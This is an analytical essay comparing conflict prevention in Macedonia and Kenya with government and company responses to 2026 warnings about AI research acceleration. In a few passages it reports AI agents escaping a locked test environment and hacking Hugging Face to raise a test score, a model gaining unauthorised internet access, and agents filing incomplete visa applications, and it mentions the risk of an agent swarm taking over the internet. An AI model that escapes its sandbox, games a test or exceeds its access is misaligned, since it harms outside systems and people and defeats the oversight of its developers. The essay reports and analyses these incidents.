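Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, and George Robertson, NATO's secretary-general, visited Macedonia repeatedly. In May they helped persuade the main Macedonian and Albanian parties to form a joint government. EU and American envoys then mediated talks at Ohrid, which produced an agreement on 13 August. It gave the Albanian language a wider official role, promised Albanians more jobs in the police and administration, and required ethnic minority support in parliament for some laws. The rebels handed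 nearly 4,000 weapons to NATO troops and disbanded.

The fighting began only after the UN force had left, as its supporters can point out, but the force could not have stopped the rebels' supplies because it had no authority to search or seize cross-border traffic. It was also designed mainly to watch for threats from abroad, while the rebels' stated grievances concerned Macedonia's own constitution. Diplomacy in 2001 probably did more to prevent a large war than the troops had done in 1992. By 2001, both sides were armed and fighting, and the mediators could offer terms that addressed their dispute.

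### Warnings before Kenya's election

In February 2007, ten months before Kenya's presidential election, the US ambassador cabled Washington that increasingly tribal politics could plunge the country into chaos, according to Pambazuka News' *Kenya* (2011). From September, Kenya's own intelligence service issued more specific warnings. It named people behind hate campaigns and areas where violence was likely, and forecast what would happen if either President Mwai Kibaki or his challenger, Raila Odinga, won.

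Daily Nation's *Use of spy agency reports could have averted chaos* reports the findings of a later official inquiry. The army had trained for the violence, but the police had not prepared, although their commissioner had the intelligence. On 22 November, a local security committee in Molo, in the Rift Valley, recommended five new police posts and more money for patrols. The inquiry found no record that anyone followed this up. The posts would have been worth paying for even if violence had been unlikely.

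Foreign governments also did little. On 1 January 2008 the journalist Michael Holman wrote that donors had ignored the warning signs for three years (Holman (2008), in *Kenya's Crisis leaves guilty stain on the west*). The political scientist Thomas Weiss is more forgiving, and thinks that little before the vote prepared Kenyans or outsiders for how fast the violence spread (Weiss (2010), in *Halting atrocities in Kenya*). The most detailed forecasts were confidential, which supports his view. But the elections of 1992 and 1997 had also been violent, so diplomats could have seen the risk without those forecasts.

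### From the first killings to the agreement

Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007. Odinga had been leading by more than a million votes when, on 30 December, the electoral commission declared Kibaki the winner. Violence began within minutes. In the Rift Valley, Kalenjin groups attacked Kikuyu, members of Kibaki's ethnic group, and on New Year's Day a mob killed more than 30 people in a church near Eldoret. Kikuyu gangs later took revenge on Luo and Kalenjin in other towns. At least 1,133 people died, 405 of them from gunshots apparently fired by police. Estimates of the number displaced range from 350,000 to more than 600,000.

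Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four former African presidents visited early in the crisis without success. In the second week of January, the African Union's chairman, President John Kufuor of Ghana, asked Kofi Annan to mediate alongside Graça Machel of Mozambique and former Tanzanian president Benjamin Mkapa. The Christian Science Monitor's *For Kenya, a month of attacks, then quick progress* credits Kenyan diplomats, businesspeople and activists, as well as foreign pressure, with bringing Annan in.

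Illness delayed Annan for a week, and he used the time to telephone foreign governments. In the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *The Prisoner of Peace* (2009), he recalls insisting on a single mediation, because rival mediators would cause confusion. Some governments wanted to impose sanctions or send ministers at once, and he asked them to wait until he called. This is Annan's own account, given in an interview with an organisation that had helped his team.

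Annan reached Nairobi on 22 January. According to Daily Nation's *How Annan got Kibaki and Raila to agree to a peace deal*, Kibaki put off their meeting to see Uganda's president, as part of an effort to keep the talks from becoming international. Within two days, Annan got Kibaki and Odinga to shake hands in public, but revenge attacks in Nakuru and Naivasha followed almost immediately.

Formal talks began on 29 January with the easier subjects. By 4 February the two sides had agreed on measures to stop the violence and help the displaced. Annan then reviewed the possible remedies for the disputed vote with the negotiators. A recount would mean opening 27,500 ballot boxes, and a new election could take a year and lead to more deaths. Once the negotiators had given up on those remedies, the remaining option was to share power.

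In mid-February, President George W. Bush sent Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice to Nairobi, where she made clear that normal relations with Washington depended on a power-sharing deal. Western governments also threatened travel bans on politicians who obstructed a deal. When the government's negotiators kept reopening settled points, Annan suspended the talks on 26 February and let journalists know which side was holding them up. Odinga's party was threatening nationwide protests within two days. *After two months of discord, finally a handshake*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a Western diplomat who said that Annan came within about five hours of flying home.

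Kibaki's team had argued that the constitution left no room for a strong prime minister. Annan therefore asked Jakaya Kikwete, Tanzania's president and by then chairman of the African Union, to tell Kibaki how he governed alongside one. Annan had also established that Kenya's attorney general would accept a short constitutional amendment as workable if asked. On 28 February, after five hours with Annan, Kikwete and Mkapa, Kibaki and Odinga signed a power-sharing agreement. Odinga became prime minister in April.

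### Whether Kenya would have got worse

Most of the victims in Kenya died before the mediation produced an agreement. A week before the agreement, International Crisis Group's *Kenya in Crisis* (2008) put the toll at more than 1,000. The mediation therefore counts as a success only if it prevented further violence.

That claim is fairly strong by George and Holl's tests for missed opportunities, because the talks had reached a turning point and the chain of events was short. Organised gangs existed on both sides, the police had shown they would shoot, and new protests were days away. Supporters had less reason to keep fighting over who should govern once their leaders had agreed to govern together.

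However, the killing had slowed before 28 February. Many threatened families had fled, which left fewer people to attack, and Kenya's business owners were losing a lot of money in the crisis. The talks may have caused some of the slowdown, since both parties had called for calm. If the mediation had failed, another round of ethnic killing would probably have followed. There is much less evidence that Kenya was heading for a genocide like Rwanda's, although fear of one helped motivate the mediators.

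The Broker's *The responsibility to prevent* accepts that the mediation helped but compares it to bandaging a wound. It argues that outsiders ignored the signs before the crisis and then favoured quick measures that would not prevent a recurrence. Power-sharing also let Kibaki keep the presidency after an election that an independent review found fundamentally flawed. Other presidents could learn from this that they can keep power by refusing to leave. Later in 2008, Robert Mugabe kept Zimbabwe's presidency through a similar deal.

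Weiss warned that Kenya's next election would be even bloodier unless the urgency of 2008 returned. In February 2009, parliament had rejected a special court for the violence, and many displaced people had not gone home. Yet the election of March 2013 was far calmer. Kenya had adopted a new constitution in 2010, which grew partly out of Annan's talks. But the electoral alliance between Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto may have mattered more. They were leading politicians from the Kikuyu and Kalenjin communities, which had fought each other in the Rift Valley.

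### What the two cases have in common

| Feature | Macedonia, 1992 | Kenya, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's consent | The president asked for the force | The president resisted outside mediation, then accepted it |
| Lead actor | The UN | Annan, for the African Union |
| Outside powers | The Security Council approved the force unanimously | The United States, the EU and the UN backed one mediation |
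| Affordable option | A few hundred soldiers with a limited task | A small team of mediators and no troops |
| Fresh memory of failure | Croatia and Bosnia | Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia |

The governments of Macedonia and Kenya consented to outside involvement, unlike those in some of the failures. Sudan's government was itself attacking civilians in Darfur in 2004, and Burundi refused the African Union's force in 2015. But consent is not enough. Rwanda's government agreed to UN peacekeepers in 1993, and the genocide still took place the following year. Consent can also be reluctant at first, as it was in Kenya, where Kibaki depended on good relations with Washington and outsiders could therefore pressure him to agree.

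Outside powers did not automatically agree either. The US State Department first congratulated Kibaki on his victory, then backed away from the statement. The Security Council's agreement on the force in Macedonia lasted six years, until the government the force was protecting gave a permanent member a reason to end it.

Governments may have acted partly because the effort required was small. Weiss contrasts Kenya with Darfur and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a serious effort would have needed far more troops and money. If outsiders choose places where modest measures might work, their successes are weak evidence of what those measures could do in harder cases.

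Memory had less predictable effects. Annan had run UN peacekeeping during the Rwandan genocide, and he said that Rwanda and Yugoslavia came to mind in Kenya. But Rwanda was on diplomats' minds just as much during the Darfur crisis of 2004, and in 1994 the memory of Somalia had made Washington less willing to act in Rwanda. Weiss also gives some credit to the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders should act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Governments endorsed it in 2005, and Weiss had directed research for the commission that proposed it. He calls it "background music" to the mediation, but Susan Rice told him that it was explicitly kept out of the Security Council's debate on Kenya.

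Comparing Macedonia and Kenya cannot show which of these five features mattered, because both cases had all five. They were also chosen because they are considered successes, so a feature they share may be just as common among failures.

### Evidence from 67 crises

Wallensteen and Möller (2004), in *Conflict Prevention*, recommend comparing crises that escalated with similar ones that did not, and following one country through several crises. Macedonia and Kenya each allow some comparison over time, but a larger sample is better for separating the effects of different influences.

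*Early Conflict Prevention in Ethnic Crises 1990-98* (Öberg, Möller and Wallensteen, 2009) covers 67 crises, some of which became wars, and examines only the measures that outsiders took before any war began. Diplomacy and relief aid were associated with a lower risk of war. Threats and coercion had no significant effect, and neither did coordination among the outsiders. Offers of rewards were associated with a higher risk, perhaps because they made it politically harder for leaders to back down.

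The result for diplomacy fits Kenya, although people there were already dying when the mediation began. The result for coordination is harder to reconcile with Annan's belief that a single mediation was essential. But with only 67 crises, a real effect could easily be too small to detect, and coordination may matter most when rivals would otherwise play mediators off against each other. The result for threats calls for the same caution, because outsiders mostly held back from coercion until fighting had started.

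Öberg and his colleagues also found that outsiders tend to act in the crises most likely to become wars, which makes prevention look less effective than it is. Suppose outsiders act in 20 crises that each have a 50% chance of war, reducing that chance to 40%, and stay out of 40 crises that each have a 20% chance. On average, their action prevents two wars, leaving eight in each group. But because the first group is half the size of the second, a simple comparison would suggest that preventive action doubles the risk of war.

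Larger datasets rely heavily on news reports, and *Identifying Conflict Prevention Measures* (Möller 2010) describes a continuing debate over whether such sources capture what diplomats and mediators would consider important. Reporters would have recorded Rice's visit to Nairobi but could easily have missed the calls Annan made from his hospital bed.

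## What carries over to warnings about AI acceleration

AI acceleration is a marked speeding-up of AI progress, in particular through AI systems doing AI research. In 2026 many of the people who build these systems warned governments about acceleration. Researchers can compare Kenya with dozens of other crises, but they have no similar set of cases for AI acceleration. Some explanations for inaction over atrocities fit the response to the 2026 warnings well, and others hardly fit at all.

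### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress, in case the world needs them, but did not ask for a pause. More than 1,200 people signed (Nolan, 2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

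In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

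On 28 September, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They urged heads of government to prepare for an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

These warnings are mostly structural. Amodei came closest to a tactical one when he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is still a claim about what a swarm could do, and he did not give a probability.

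### Whether the warnings are accurate

A government is not at fault for ignoring a warning that gave it no good reason to act. Warnings about AI acceleration rest mainly on evidence from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Each company measured itself, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

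The share of work that AI automates differs from the resulting speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster, because 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35. Doubling the pace this way would require automating half the work. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. The gain from automating 26% could still exceed 35%, because AI systems can also do work that people would not have had time for.

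The prediction of an explosion concerns full automation. A company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, so it could have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. In a simple model with fixed hardware, where research effort grows in step with that efficiency,

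time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If r is 1.9, it takes 28% less, and if r is 0.8, it takes 19% more. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article in Chinese, reports that the 22 researchers cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if AI took over all the research and returns stayed similar, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

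The lower estimate is not far above 1, and all three come from past data, so returns could fall once AI does the research. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that limited hardware, diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

Independent evidence does not settle whether warnings about AI acceleration are correct. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. It considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, and the best systems had reached that range by the spring of 2026, so its measurements cannot confirm that progress sped up that summer. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring, the median expert expected AI to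 outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations by 2050, assuming this happens this century. The institute thinks the median expert underestimates progress.

There is therefore good evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research. It is much less certain that overall progress has sharply accelerated, and the likelihood of an intelligence explosion is unknown. This is enough to justify preparation that requires little sacrifice, which is most of what the employees asked for. Amodei's call to slow down now needs stronger evidence because it would require a larger sacrifice.

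### Attention, wording and access to information

Leaders have paid attention to these warnings. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council in September. Late that month, President Trump and the House speaker met AI executives. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes growing voter pressure on Congress to slow or curb AI. During the Rwandan genocide, by contrast, Clinton never convened his senior advisers to discuss the killing.

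The warners chose their words with their audience in mind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the July statement attracted so many signatures partly because it used the word "pacing" instead of "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers. The signatures are therefore evidence of wide support for preparing, but not of a shared view of the risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes other signatories who were much less sure. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

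Lack of information may be a bigger problem than lack of attention. Companies hold the best information on how fast they are automating their research, and they decide what to release. UN headquarters had a similar problem when it depended on divided staff in Myanmar. The 22 researchers want auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on the share of research that AI does, the rate of progress and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. By November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and OpenAI had promised to do the same. A company can withdraw this access unless a law requires it.

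### The official in charge

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term he had ordered federal agencies to use for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

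Clayton can receive warnings, and he may soon receive more. On 17 October he said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Officials told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

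He also reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, whereas Obama's Atrocities Prevention Board was a committee of assistant secretaries. This should make it easier to get a decision, but no known rule requires one when a warning arrives. The force is supposed to recommend action under existing law. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the government is not presenting the force as a conventional regulator. The public accounts don't mention a separate budget for Clayton or any power to stop a company from training a model.

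Clayton's task also combines two aims that can conflict, keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting the public. A British official responsible for both good relations with the Emirates and preventing atrocities in Sudan could have faced a similar conflict. Clayton compares his approach to aviation, where the government promoted both flying and safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the safety regulator's duties.

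On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate law enforcement involving AI and to work with Clayton. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's main concern as misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. A company that automates its research too quickly might not break any law, so the task force could do little about it.

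### Staying ahead of China

In the case of El Fasher, critics had to infer that Britain was protecting its relationship with the Emirates, whereas American officials state their competing aim openly. On 30 September Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing it would be unwise for the United States to back away while other countries went ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal* a few days later.

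This is good evidence that competition with China limits the American response, but it does not show a lack of political will. Clayton argues that being first will make the United States better able to deal with AI's dangers. If he believes that, he opposes slowing down because he expects a slowdown to make the country less safe.

The Chinese reaction gives some support to his doubts about cooperation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not commit either side to slow down.

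At home, the White House has relied on a voluntary accord. The leading companies signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei later argued that only a law would ensure widespread compliance. A law may become more likely in 2027, after Democratic gains. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that those gains will lead to investigations of the companies.

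### What made companies pause

Anthropic once had something close to a trigger, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer a slower race.

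Yet companies did pause in 2026, mostly without a condition agreed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Company's response | Known condition set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses model training | None |
| September | OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" for cyber risk | It limits the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | Threshold in its safety framework |
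| September | An OpenAI model gets unauthorised internet access | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of most of its capable models | None |
| November | Anthropic wants better safeguards for its next model | It delays the main stage of training by at least six weeks | None |
| From November | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | It waits 14 days before using the model to improve successors' capabilities | Its new waiting rule |

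OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents, much as the American threat to defend Gorazde followed the massacre at Srebrenica. But Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. He plans to extend it if the safeguards are not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, so Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress.

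The critical threshold, by contrast, led OpenAI to restrict access to the model, but it did not keep such models off the market. On 6 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which also has a critical rating, according to a headline in 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

The 14-day wait comes closest to an automatic trigger because it begins when a model finishes training and needs no further decision. But Anthropic judges whether a model advances the frontier, and it could avoid the wait by deciding that a model does not, much as the Obama administration avoided deciding whether a coup had taken place in Egypt.

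*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed turning such limits into law. Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. He left the regulator to define which models the law would cover. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit, rising as safeguards improve, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI wants to track progress by measuring how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki admitted that companies calculate this measure differently. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limit.

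Both proposals would need the government's help. If competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

### Where the comparison fails

*There are no past cases.* Analysts can use past mass killings to estimate how many of their alarms will be false. No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can do the same for AI. This makes a response less likely, because officials who want to wait can ask for evidence that does not yet exist. Earlier warnings may also count against the present ones. Amodei himself thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because AI was then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

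*The people who warn about AI also build it and profit from it.* Raymond's lab gave up American government money so that it could publish freely on Sudan. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei called for new laws, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In 2025, David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

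Meyer found that officials look for the self-interest behind a warning, so the warners' interests probably make a government response less likely, though they do not make the warning false. Some opponents of slowing down have interests too, such as Jensen Huang, who advises Trump and runs Nvidia, which sells most AI chips. Some warners have given something up, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Unlike Raymond, company leaders can act on their own warnings, which makes voluntary measures more likely.

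*The danger would fall on the decision-makers' own countries.* A massacre in Darfur did little political damage to British and American leaders at home. An AI system that escaped control could harm their own voters, which makes some response more likely. Governments spend heavily on aviation safety for a similar reason. But the danger does not necessarily make leaders more likely to slow AI development. A country that slows alone bears all the disadvantages while others share the benefit, and leaders who fear a rival's AI may try harder to build theirs first.

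*Delay gives up benefits.* Preventing a massacre costs money and may put soldiers at risk, but it does not delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because of a slowdown of a year or two. That makes leaders less likely to accept such a slowdown, although a six-week delay or a better reporting system would give up very little.

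*No tested response exists.* Diplomats have mediated in many crises, so researchers can compare the results, but nobody has yet slowed AI progress across several competing companies and countries. The 22 researchers propose limits on the growth of AI's abilities, isolated research environments, emergency plans and a power to halt high-stakes experiments, but these are untried. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work will make AI turn out well. Doubt about the remedies makes large measures less likely and is a good reason to test smaller ones early.

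*Governments may have less time to respond.* Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Raymond gave about four months' warning before the RSF could attack El Fasher, and Clayton's force has about as long to write its report. If AI progress became ten times as fast, those 120 days would bring as much progress as more than three years do now. Governments would be less likely to respond in time, even if they believed every warning. Waiting periods and compulsory reports would be less affected if they were already law when the acceleration began.
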